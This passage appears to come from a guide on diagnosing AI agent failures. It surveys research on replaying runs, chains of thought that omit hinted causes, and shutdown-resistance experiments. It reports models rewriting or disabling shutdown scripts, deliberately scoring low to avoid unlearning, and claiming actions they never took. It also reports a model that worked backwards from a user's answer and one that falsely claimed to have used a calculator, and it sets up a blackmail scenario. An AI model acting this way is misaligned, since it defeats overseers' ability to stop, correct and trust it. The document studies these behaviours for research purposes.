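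This diagnosis rests on recorded events, since the log records a failed call to a missing package whatever the model wrote about it. But the agent might have failed those tasks even with the packages. Meng and colleagues tested this by adding them, and GPT-4o's solve rate rose from 68.6% to 78%. The improvement is good evidence that the environment had been holding the agent back, although an overall rate doesn't show which failures the missing packages had caused. A developer who had looked only at the original score might have tried to improve the model instead.

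### What a successful replay proves

If an edited run succeeds, the edit was enough to rescue it that time. As with prompt edits, the developer also needs to know how often the run succeeds without the edit, which means replaying it from the same checkpoint with the original action.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this control into their score. They restore a failed run to the state before step t, replace the agent's action aₜ with a new action a′, and let the agent continue k times. If Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

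ρ̂(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

They used 62 failed runs from a simulated back office of an online shop, with five continuations for each term. Although they had selected failures that the agent tended to repeat, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded when they replayed the agent's own action at a random step. Thirteen models each read the logs and chose one step and one replacement action. Grok 4.7 scored highest, at 51.3 percentage points above the control, but the differences between models were too small to rank them.

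Ma and colleagues report no such control for DoVer. They compared it with two methods that criticise the final answer and try to improve it, and neither rescued any of the 26 GAIA tasks from Who&When. This suggests that intervening earlier helps, but doesn't show how often an unedited replay from the same point would have worked. Canale and Soulis cite a much lower rate of 6.9% for unguided reruns in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), so the rate evidently depends a lot on the agents and tasks. DoVer's 17.6% lies between the two figures.

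Requiring two successes out of three only partly protects against luck. If each unedited replay succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least two successes is 3p² − 2p³, which is about 1% for p = 6.9% but 19% for p = 27.7%. At the higher rate, luck alone could produce about as many validated hypotheses as DoVer found on the harder tasks.

The replay also has to start from the right state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model. Copies restored from the same snapshot behaved alike, but in 9 of 24 states they behaved differently from the original run. This rose to 20 of 24 when simulated tool failures were more frequent. The snapshot had left out the position of the random number generator that decided when a tool failed, and saving that position removed every difference. The final grades were the same throughout, so a developer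 who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. Runs on live websites are even harder to replay, because a checkpoint can restore an agent's browsing history but not a page that has changed.

### A repair is not necessarily the cause

Even a well-controlled replay doesn't show that the edited step was where the failure began, because edits at different steps can each rescue the same run. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent a faulty email at step 43. Nine of the thirteen models rewrote the email, and four or five of the five continuations then succeeded, compared with one without the edit. Two other models had the agent look up a particular order at step 34, and three of five continuations then succeeded, compared with none without the edit.

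To see what would, suppose that the shop's assistant can now issue refunds. A customer returns a faulty kettle that cost £40. The shop's 2026 policy adds £5 for postage when goods are faulty, so the right refund is £45. At step 4 the assistant opens the 2025 policy, which doesn't mention postage. At step 9 it writes "the policy covers the purchase price only" and refunds £40. The developer tries two repairs, with twenty replays each and twenty unedited replays from the same point:

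| Repair | Correct with the edit | Correct without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 4: open the 2026 policy instead | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | +85 points |
| Step 9: refund £45 instead | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | +100 points |

The repair at step 9 scores higher but explains less about the failure, because entering the correct amount would fix the run whether the assistant had read the wrong policy, overlooked the fault in the kettle or added incorrectly. It also wouldn't prevent the same mistake with the next customer.

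The repair at step 4 supports a more useful hypothesis, that the assistant refunded too little because it relied on the old policy. The stated reason at step 9 also supports this hypothesis. It accurately describes the document the assistant had read, but doesn't mention that the document was out of date. The developer can test the hypothesis by changing the postage in the 2026 policy to £7. If the refunds change to £47, the assistant is using that clause, and the repair didn't work merely by making the assistant more careful.

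That doesn't explain why the assistant chose the old policy. Perhaps the file list showed it first. The developer can swap the order of the two files and resample from just before step 4. If the assistant now usually opens the 2026 policy, the order of the list was a cause too, and the shop can fix the fault by deleting the old file, without changing the assistant.

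## Planted hints and simple sums: reasons that leave out the cause

The order of a file list can lead an assistant to open the wrong file without the list ever appearing in its reasons. To find out how often a rationale leaves out a cause like this, researchers plant one themselves. They then know at least one thing that a complete rationale would have to mention. The usual experiment has four steps:

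1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, with a cue that points to a different, wrong answer. The cue might be a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer the cue suggests.
4. Read the rationale in those cases and record whether it mentions the cue.

If the cue changes the answer on 20 of 100 questions, and five of those 20 rationales mention it, the mention rate is 25%. The other 80 questions don't count, because a rationale needn't mention a cue that didn't change the answer.

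### From reordered options to reasoning models

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this design in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). For one cue, they put worked examples before each question and reordered the examples' options so that the correct one always had the same letter. As Barez and colleagues recount, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the new question, and their chains of thought never mentioned the reordering. When the letter was wrong, the models wrote detailed arguments for it. This bias lowered accuracy by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

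Both models are long obsolete, and neither was a reasoning model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to MMLU and GPQA questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that included it, so a long, careful-looking chain is no reason to assume that nothing was left out. When reinforcement learning made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

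Training a model to reason seems to make it mention hints more often. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, mentioned them only 7% of the time.

### Twelve newer models and two ways of judging them

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment on twelve open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints. Five of the hints were in words, and these switched 10,276 answers to the wrong option they suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear tendency for larger models to acknowledge hints more often.

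These rates are much higher than those of Chen and colleagues, but newer models don't account for all of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1 was in both experiments, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the new judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment.

A second method of judging the same cases gave an overall rate of 82.6%. It first searched the reasoning for telltale words, such as "professor", and counted any match as an acknowledgment. Three other models then judged the chains without a match. Sonnet, by contrast, had to decide in every case whether the reasoning depended on the hint or only mentioned it.

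| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, word search first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata contains an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

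Young concludes from Sonnet's figures that models are less likely to acknowledge social pressure, such as an expert's opinion, than rule-breaking. But the professor hint ranks first in the last column, so the conclusion depends on which judge is used. Many chains evidently named the professor without giving the professor's opinion as the reason for the answer. The looser count may be more useful for debugging, because a developer who sees the word "professor" has a possible cause to test, whether or not the chain gives the opinion as the reason.

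Some of the apparent omissions may also be false alarms, because the hint may not have caused the answer to change. Any change to a prompt can switch an uncertain answer, and Young ran each question only once with each hint. The sixth hint, which moved the target answer to the first position, switched only 186 of 5,976 answers. If we take 186 as a rough upper limit on accidental switches, they could make up to 29% of the 650 cases in the table's first row.

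A developer who sees only a model's final answers loses most of the clues about the hint. Using a word search alone, Young found hint-related words in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young describes the difference as suppression, but the prompt asked the model to select exactly one answer, which gave it little reason to discuss the hint in the final answer.

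### Cues that arrive through a tool

The shop's assistant would learn about the spring sale from an order record it looks up with a tool, not from the customer's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of the information matters, using 15 open-weight models. The largest was DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters.

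Gema and colleagues used cues that revealed what a user would like to hear. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue indicated the user's politics. Cues appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, and were either plain summaries of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. The researchers then checked whether the model said in its reasoning that it intended to tailor its answer to the preference, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the cue.

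All 15 models stated this intention less often when the cue came from a tool, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. In a separate test of 11 models, each identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, so the models hadn't simply missed the less obvious cues. When the researchers compared cues of similar clarity, the models still stated the intention more often with plain summaries.

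To count silent cue-following among all the answers, Gema and colleagues calculate

UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR)

CFR is the share of answers that follow the cue, and VCR is the share of those answers whose reasoning includes a stated intention to follow it. If half the answers follow the cue and 60% of those include the stated intention, the rate of silent following is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. This rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher on every model when the cue came from a tool result. Some of these answers probably matched the cue's preference by coincidence, although the researchers counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue. If cues from tools are also weaker, coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches there and exaggerate the gap.

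Telling a model to explain what influenced its answer doesn't reliably bring out the missing cause. Gema and colleagues added an instruction to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer. The gap in silent following between tool results and user messages narrowed on seven models and widened on four. On the three Qwen models, it narrowed mostly because the models became more silent about cues in the user's message.

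### Incomplete or unfaithful

The blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024) argues that such tests reject only a very naive picture, in which the question leads to the chain of thought and the chain alone determines the answer. People also leave out factors when they explain their decisions, and nobody expects a complete list. Zaman and Srivastava backed this objection with experiments in December 2025, and they regard many rationales that leave out a cause as incomplete rather than unfaithful.

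The experiments used three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in the metadata, and black squares marking the suggested answer. In the three small models tested first, when adding a hint switched the answer, the chain of thought left out the hint at least 80% of the time, much as in earlier work. Each chain that omitted the hint was then replaced with three dots. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, so those answers had depended on the written steps even though the steps didn't mention the hint. For two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, the share of answers that changed reached 72% with the black squares.

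If a chain leaves out the hint only because it is a short selection from many factors, another sample might select differently. Zaman and Srivastava therefore drew 128 samples for each question. If n samples switch to the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k chosen samples mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n. With the professor hint, Google's Gemma-3-4B reached almost 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, extra samples barely helped the small models, though Qwen-3-32B improved on all three hints.

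This is useful to a developer, who can read sixteen rationales instead of one. It is weaker evidence about any single rationale that omits the hint, because the measure can be high even when few rationales mention it. If all 128 samples switch answers and ten mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention is 8% with one sample and 75% with sixteen.

Zaman and Srivastava reply that if models were faithful only at random, the curves should rise similarly for every hint. But a hint that the model mentions once in a thousand samples would also give a nearly flat curve, reaching only 1.6% at k = 16. Their automatic judge also agreed poorly with human labels. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the three-dots test on chains with no hint words and reached the same conclusions, but that check doesn't cover the sampling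 curves.

Their last experiment tested whether an unmentioned hint can act through the written steps. Let x be the question and x_h the question with the hint, and let c and c_h be the chains the model writes in each case. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, the two effects are averages over many questions:

direct effect = E[p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)]

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)]

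The researchers measure the direct effect by adding the hint but keeping the chain the model wrote without it. They measure the indirect effect by removing the hint and inserting the chain the model wrote with the hint present. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains didn't mention the professor. A chain can carry the hint's influence by arguing for the suggested answer or against the other answers.

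These results show that the written steps can affect the answer, but not that the steps were needed in the original run. If the hint had already led the model to C, the model could still write an argument that would lead it to C without the hint. The results also don't help a reader find the hint, because someone who edits a step might change the answer but would have no reason to look at the professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava say they are not claiming that all chains of thought are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous.

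### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments show that a rationale left something out, but not what the model computed. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked at the computation directly in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. They used attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features influence one another and the output on one particular prompt. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or a number ending in 9. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced the method, which works roughly as follows:

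1. Train a replacement model that imitates parts of the original with components that are easier to interpret. The one for Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run it on the prompt and add correction terms wherever its activity differs from the original's.
3. Calculate how strongly each feature influences later features and the output, and remove the weak links. The remaining graph is a hypothesis about the original model.
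4. Suppress or swap the important features in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

When Haiku added 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer. Its features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a sum near 92. The other worked out the last digit. Its feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 led to a sum ending in 5. Together the routes gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

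Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it got the answer. It replied that it added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn this method at school, and it gives the right answer. But when the researchers made a graph for the 95 in this conversation, they found the same features as before.

A test in another context supports their reading of the last-digit feature. Haiku also used the feature to complete a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, predicting the year 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature that adds two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the feature was affecting the last digit and not merely active at the same time.

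Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that even then it captures only a small part of the mechanism. The graph can't rule out that the model also did something like carrying, but it does show two important routes that the explanation leaves out.

### A cosine worked out backwards

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a case in which the user gave the model a hint. Haiku had to find cos(23423), which it can't calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Haiku's chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8 and multiplied it by 5 to get 4. In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.

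In the graph, the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5, the number the model was about to multiply by. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the chain consistently ended at the new one. Changing the suggested answer had no such effect when the problem was the square root of 0.64, which Haiku can calculate. The model always found that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct result, though with some second-guessing.

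The cosine chain is misleading as well as incomplete. It presents 0.8 as a result that leads to 4, when the model had worked backward from 4 to get 0.8. A reader can't see this from the text, because the arithmetic looks the same in both directions. Any developer could run the test with different suggested answers, because it requires no access to the model's internals.

In a version without a suggested answer, Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the method could have missed one. The graphs also don't show why the model used the hint, because the method doesn't trace why a model attends to particular parts of the prompt.

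### Why the text and the computation diverge

Many parts of a model work in parallel, but a chain of thought is a single sequence of sentences. Barez and colleagues give the example of dividing 24 by 3, where a model may recall the result, recognise it from the eight times table and compute the division at the same time. A short explanation usually describes one of these routes and omits the others, even if they also contributed to the answer.

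Some of these routes could each produce the answer alone, so when one is blocked, another can take over. Researchers call this redundancy the Hydra effect. Barez and colleagues describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain of thought. Much of the evidence comes from smaller models, so it is unclear how well the details carry over to larger ones.

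A test can also make a true explanation look false when a decision has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose the shop's assistant refuses the kettle return both because of the spring sale and because it miscounted the days, and either would be enough. Removing the sale from the order record leaves the refusal rate unchanged, so the sale looks irrelevant. To see the sale's effect, the developer would also have to correct the date problem.

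A model also learns to explain a task separately from learning to do it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, whereas training directly shapes how it adds, favoring whatever produces the right output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains the sum the same way. People who write about addition describe carrying the one, so the model also describes carrying the one, although it uses a different method.

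This would explain why such reasons are often plausible. A model that has learned from what people write about returns could cite the spring sale as its reason whether or not the sale had affected its answer.

### Repairs that follow from believing the rationale

In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, the correct option in the worked examples always had the same letter, but the models' explanations justified their wrong answers from the content of the questions. A developer who believed these explanations would conclude that the models lacked knowledge of the subject, and might add facts to the prompt or train them on more examples. But the models could still keep choosing the same letter if the pattern remained in the worked examples. Shuffling the options would remove the pattern, and comparing the error rates before and after would show how much of the error it had caused.

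If a model takes its answers from a key hidden in the metadata, the developer might not change anything. When the key is correct, the model gives right answers with plausible reasoning, and the developer concludes that it has mastered the subject. The developer notices the mistake only when the model has to answer questions without a key. Removing the metadata and running the same questions again would reveal it earlier.

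Haiku's sum was correct, but suppose a model that adds in the same way answers 85 and explains that it forgot to carry the 1. The developer might train it to explain carrying more carefully. The last digit is right, though, so the fault may lie in the route that estimates the size of the sum, and better explanations after the answer might not affect that route. Asking the model to write out the carrying before it answers could work better, even if the diagnosis is wrong, because it would give the model a different method to follow.

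The natural repair for the cosine is to give the model a calculator, which would correct the value of 0.8 and perhaps this answer. But the model had adjusted its calculation to reach the number the user suggested, and it could do the same with an estimate or a judgement that no calculator can check. To find that fault, the developer would have to leave out the suggested answer, or try several different ones, and see whether the model's answer changes with the suggestion.

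## Shutdown resistance: testing a reason found in the model's reasoning

In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do and what drives them, reported that some models sabotage their own shutdown to finish a task. In its tests, a model solves simple maths problems by running commands on a computer, including one that fetches the next problem. Partway through, the model sees a message saying that the computer will shut down the next time the model fetches a problem. The model can fetch it anyway and leave the task unfinished, or it can first disable the shutdown, for example by rewriting the script that carries it out.

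*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a larger version of the experiment with thirteen models. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

These models may resist shutdown because they have a drive to survive, in which case they would resist it during any task. Or they may fail to determine which instruction takes priority, solving all the problems or accepting the shutdown. These explanations call for different fixes, because a clearer prompt might settle the priority, but a survival drive would probably come from training.

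### Reading the reasoning, then editing the instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests which explanation was right, mainly using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Palisade hadn't yet shared its code, so the researchers built a similar environment from its published transcripts. Gemini had to keep requesting tasks until it received the message "Done" and then submit all its answers together, so a shutdown partway through would lose all its answers. When Gemini made its third request, it learned that the next one would shut it down.

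The researchers counted an episode as compliant only if Gemini's next action was to request another task. Palisade had counted only successful sabotage as resistance. A model that looked at the shutdown script and then let the computer shut down would therefore pass Palisade's test and fail this one.

With no advance warning, Gemini complied in only 7% of episodes. But nobody had told it to accept a shutdown, and some of what it did instead was fairly harmless, such as trying to submit its answers early or save them. The researchers then warned Gemini in the first message that a shutdown notice might come and that it must comply. Compliance rose to 84%. In the other 16%, Gemini sometimes only looked through the files, but it also tried to rename a file or remove the permission to run the shutdown script.

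The researchers read what Gemini wrote just after the shutdown notice. Whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to find a way to complete its main task, or at least keep its progress. This suggested a cause to test but was not yet evidence for it, because Gemini might have mentioned the unfinished task just as often when it complied. The researchers therefore rewrote the first message to put shutdown above every other instruction, and tried two other variations.

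| Setting | Immediate compliance in 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|
| No warning | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown notice may come and Gemini must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No priority stated, but the shutdown comes after Gemini submits its answers | 100% |

The researchers had written the new instructions after reading Gemini's reasoning, so they checked whether the wording also worked on other models. They ran the last three settings on o3 and o4-mini, both OpenAI models, with 500 samples each, and neither model resisted.

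### Which explanation the tests support

The priority instruction tests the explanation that Gemini didn't know which demand took priority, and compliance rose, as expected if that explanation is right. But the new message also told Gemini to keep requesting tasks, because it had sometimes stopped without running any command, apparently thinking this was how to accept a shutdown. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have been attempts to obey. Thorstad attributes the improvement to the instruction to keep requesting tasks, while Google DeepMind attributes it to the priority instruction. Testing each change alone would show how much each contributed.

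If Gemini had a survival drive, the threat of replacement should have made it comply less. It didn't, but the test was not very sensitive. The priority instruction was still in place and compliance was already at 100%, so the test could have revealed only a drive strong enough to override an explicit command. In *Why did my model do that?*, Aditya and Gerson found that some causes in another environment had a visible effect only after stronger ones were removed.

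Adding the threat to the setting with 84% compliance would have been more informative. Palisade did something similar. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that telling models they would never run again modestly increased sabotage in those that already showed it. This is some evidence for a survival motive, although the dramatic message may also make the situation seem less real.

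The late shutdown best separates the two explanations. It came after the models had submitted their answers, so a model that couldn't decide between the task and the shutdown no longer had to choose. A model that values its survival would have had as much to lose as before, and there was no priority instruction that could suppress a survival drive. All three models complied every time, which is strong evidence against a large survival drive in this environment, though zero failures can't prove that the true rate is zero. But a model that wanted to stay on only to finish its work would also have complied.

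### The idea that the shutdown was a puzzle

Gemini's reasoning also often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was a trick and that the real challenge was to finish the maths despite it. One of the researchers later compared the situation to an escape room. The maths is trivial and the shutdown warning is sudden and dramatic, so a player might well assume that getting around the warning is part of the game.

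The researchers had Gemini itself classify the reasoning in the non-compliant episodes, and people checked a sample of its judgements. The puzzle idea appeared in 33% of these episodes without the warning and 89% with it. This doesn't mean the warning made the idea more common, because there were far fewer non-compliant episodes by then. Out of 1,000 episodes, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

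| | Non-compliant, with the puzzle idea | Non-compliant, without it |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 310 | 620 |
| Warning | 140 | 20 |

The warning removed nearly all the non-compliance in runs where the puzzle idea was absent from the model's reasoning, but only about half where it was present. Perhaps Gemini's remaining non-compliance came less from confusion about which instruction took priority than from uncertainty about whether the shutdown notice was part of the game. The priority instruction could have solved either problem, because a model looking for the solution to a puzzle could also take it to mean that the solution is to accept the shutdown.

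The researchers counted how often the puzzle idea appeared but didn't test whether it affected Gemini's behaviour. A reason that a model states often may not be an important cause of what it does. Aditya and Gerson had the model Kimi K2.5 improve a funding email for a company whose product was used for mass surveillance, and the model sometimes disclosed the surveillance to the investors. Removing the ethically troubling content reduced the disclosure rate from 65% to 35%, the largest effect of any single edit, although ethics was not the motive the model cited most often.

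One could test the puzzle idea by telling the model that the shutdown notice comes from routine maintenance and isn't part of the exercise, without saying which instruction has priority. If compliance rose well above 84%, the idea probably contributed to the resistance. A small forum study, *AI self preservation is probably due to instruction*, came closest to running this test. Gemini 3 Pro also treated Anthropic's blackmail scenarios like puzzles, and it misbehaved much less after the researchers added instructions against rationalising harm. But they combined those instructions with a stricter ranking of the model's goals, so we can't credit the improvement to either change alone.

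### Palisade's clarified prompts

While Google DeepMind was preparing its results, Palisade published a follow-up in which its own clarified instructions reduced resistance but did not eliminate it. Thorstad gives figures from Palisade's larger study. A request in the user's message to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the message added that it should comply even if this interfered with its current task. The rate fell to 2% only when the message gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

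Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the prompts DeepMind had written. The researchers concluded that models are very sensitive to the wording of instructions. They also argued that both sets of prompts had greatly increased compliance, which one wouldn't expect if the models had a strong and robust survival drive. They accepted that a mild preference for survival was possible, but thought this environment was too noisy to measure one.

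BlueDot Impact's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a one-week replication project, tested the competing prompts in Palisade's own code. o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt, and in none of another 100 with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. The disagreement seems to come from the prompts rather than differences between the two environments, at least for this model.

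Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, disagrees that better wording solves the problem. In *All Compute Is Food*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Ladish said Palisade had tested Google DeepMind's exact prompts and some models still sometimes resisted. Ladish did not say how often. The claim is compatible with the replication because the replication covered only one model.

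Ladish also said that Google DeepMind had left out the explanation Palisade considered most likely, a strong drive to complete tasks. On this account, reinforcement learning has trained models to pursue solutions so hard that they may understand an instruction to stop and still ignore it. Ladish doesn't think current models consistently prefer to survive.

The late-shutdown test can't distinguish a task-completion drive from unclear priorities, because neither gives a model a reason to resist once the work is done. Grok 4's results fit Ladish's explanation better, because confusion doesn't easily explain a 67% resistance rate when the instruction covers exactly the case where shutdown interrupts the task. Confusion is still enough to explain Gemini's resistance, since Gemini complied every time under clear instructions.

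One could test this more directly by copying a run at the moment the shutdown notice arrives and asking the copy which instruction has priority. If the copies reliably answer that shutdown does, but the original runs still disable the script, the models probably aren't confused about the instructions.

### Whether an instruction can hide a motive

A commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected to the reasoning behind the priority test. Staying switched on is instrumentally convergent, meaning that it helps with almost any goal, so a model with a goal has a reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Current models also give great weight to explicit instructions, so a clear command might stop the resistance even if the model had recognised that avoiding shutdown would help it. In the same way, entering the right refund for the kettle would have fixed that run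 whatever had caused the mistake. The commenter thought this explained the results better than ambiguous instructions did, and doubted that developers could keep adding a command for every harmful shortcut a model might find.

One of the researchers replied by separating a narrow form of this reasoning, in which the model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt the task it has just been given, from a general form, in which training has made the model try to preserve itself in any situation. The researcher agreed that the results don't rule out the general form. But the narrow form, together with a tendency to follow instructions, is enough to explain everything they observed, so the researcher no longer considers this environment evidence for a general tendency toward self-preservation.

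The commenter was not reassured, because a model with no lasting drive to stay on could still conclude in each conversation that staying on would help. The researcher thought the important question was whether developers can control a model's goals in each conversation. If they can, they could also add constraints that override the task, which would make the worst outcomes much easier to avoid. But the researcher doubted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have been enough here, because the model doesn't know what the user intends in such a strange situation.

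The objection is serious for the priority and replacement tests, since both included the command. It is weaker against the late-shutdown test, which had no such command and gives the best reason to doubt that these models value survival for its own sake. Neither side denies that Gemini tried to avoid shutdown so it could finish its task, which is also the reason it gave. They disagree about how dangerous that motive would be in a more capable model.

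These tests also don't cover goals that a model has acquired in training. Another commenter suggested testing such a goal in place of the maths task, and one of the researchers expected resistance to be stronger in that case. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a method for adding shutdown requests to other agent tasks, also tests only goals given in the prompt. It measures only what an agent does after a request arrives, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never making the request would count as fully compliant.

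### Later tests

In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model had to patrol a room by controlling a robot dog. When it saw a person press a button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", it sometimes prevented the shutdown, for example by changing the code. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it. The model again had an unfinished task, so the result doesn't help distinguish a survival drive from the other explanations.

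Zhang and colleagues came closer to separating them. In their 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept deletion, retraining or the loss of some access. Across 15 models, the agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such an outcome in 26.4% of episodes, with rates ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the researchers changed the consequence from deletion to a restriction, agents blocked the outcome in 12% of episodes, down from 24%.

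This suggests that the threat to the agent matters, but deletion may also interfere more with the agent's work than a restriction does. The agents' stated reasons help somewhat to separate these explanations. Making the consequence less severe was the only change that reduced how often agents cited their own fate, while four other changes reduced how often they cited the task. The two kinds of reason therefore depended on different features of the situation, so they are less likely to have been interchangeable excuses. That still doesn't make each individual reason reliable. In 43% of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but, according to the tool log, never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken.

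Shutdown resistance may not require a conflict with an emphasised goal either. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes experiments whose prompts reportedly didn't emphasise a goal. In one of them, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the mechanism for shutting down another model. However, the article also reports that a separate team at Google DeepMind found almost no scheming or sabotage for self-preservation once prompts stopped emphasising the model's goal.

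Other researchers have since used the same method of reading the reasoning and then editing the environment. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, applies it to six environments and describes the chain of thought as "not always faithful" but "a rich source of hypotheses". In *How to design environments for understanding model motives*, Gerson and Aditya recommend clarifying the task's priorities. If this eliminates the behaviour, they say, it was probably an artefact of unclear instructions. They conclude that unclear instructions, not self-preservation, explain the resistance in Palisade's environment. This conclusion is stronger than Google DeepMind's, and the objection about hidden motives applies to it directly.

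That objection applies less to their own example. They told DeepSeek-R1 that it was being evaluated for deployment, and it then read in a file that a score above 50% in arithmetic would lead to unlearning instead of deployment. R1 could score nearly 100%, but in about 60% of runs it scored 50% or less. In its reasoning, R1 often quoted a sentence from the prompt about wanting to determine whether it could be deployed. It had apparently concluded that the user wanted it to be deployed, and that the user therefore wanted a low score.

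In one version of the test, Gerson and Aditya deleted the misleading sentence, made the file longer and moved the passage about the consequences to a change log at the bottom, with a note that the policy still applied. The share of low scores fell to 4.2%, close to the rate R1 would produce through ordinary mistakes. Unlike Google DeepMind's priority instruction, this edit didn't order the model to ignore its own interests, so a motive to avoid unlearning could still have affected the score. But the edit also made the threat less prominent, so R1 may have paid less attention to it. A better test would delete only the misleading sentence and leave the threat where it was.

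## Blackmail in a test scenario: testing a stated motive

The shutdown experiments tested a stated reason by rewriting the model's instructions. If researchers can make a model continue from any point in its chain of thought, they can also remove the reason there and see whether the behaviour changes. Macar and colleagues did this for a well-known test scenario in which models blackmailed an executive and often wrote that they had to survive.

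### The scenario and the motives in the text

In an experiment that Anthropic published in June 2025, a model plays Alex, an AI agent that reads and sends email at a fictional company, Summit Bridge. Alex learns from the emails that the new chief technology officer, Kyle Johnson, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and replace it with another system. Other emails show that Johnson is having an affair. In the main version, Alex also has the goal of serving American interests, which the company is abandoning.

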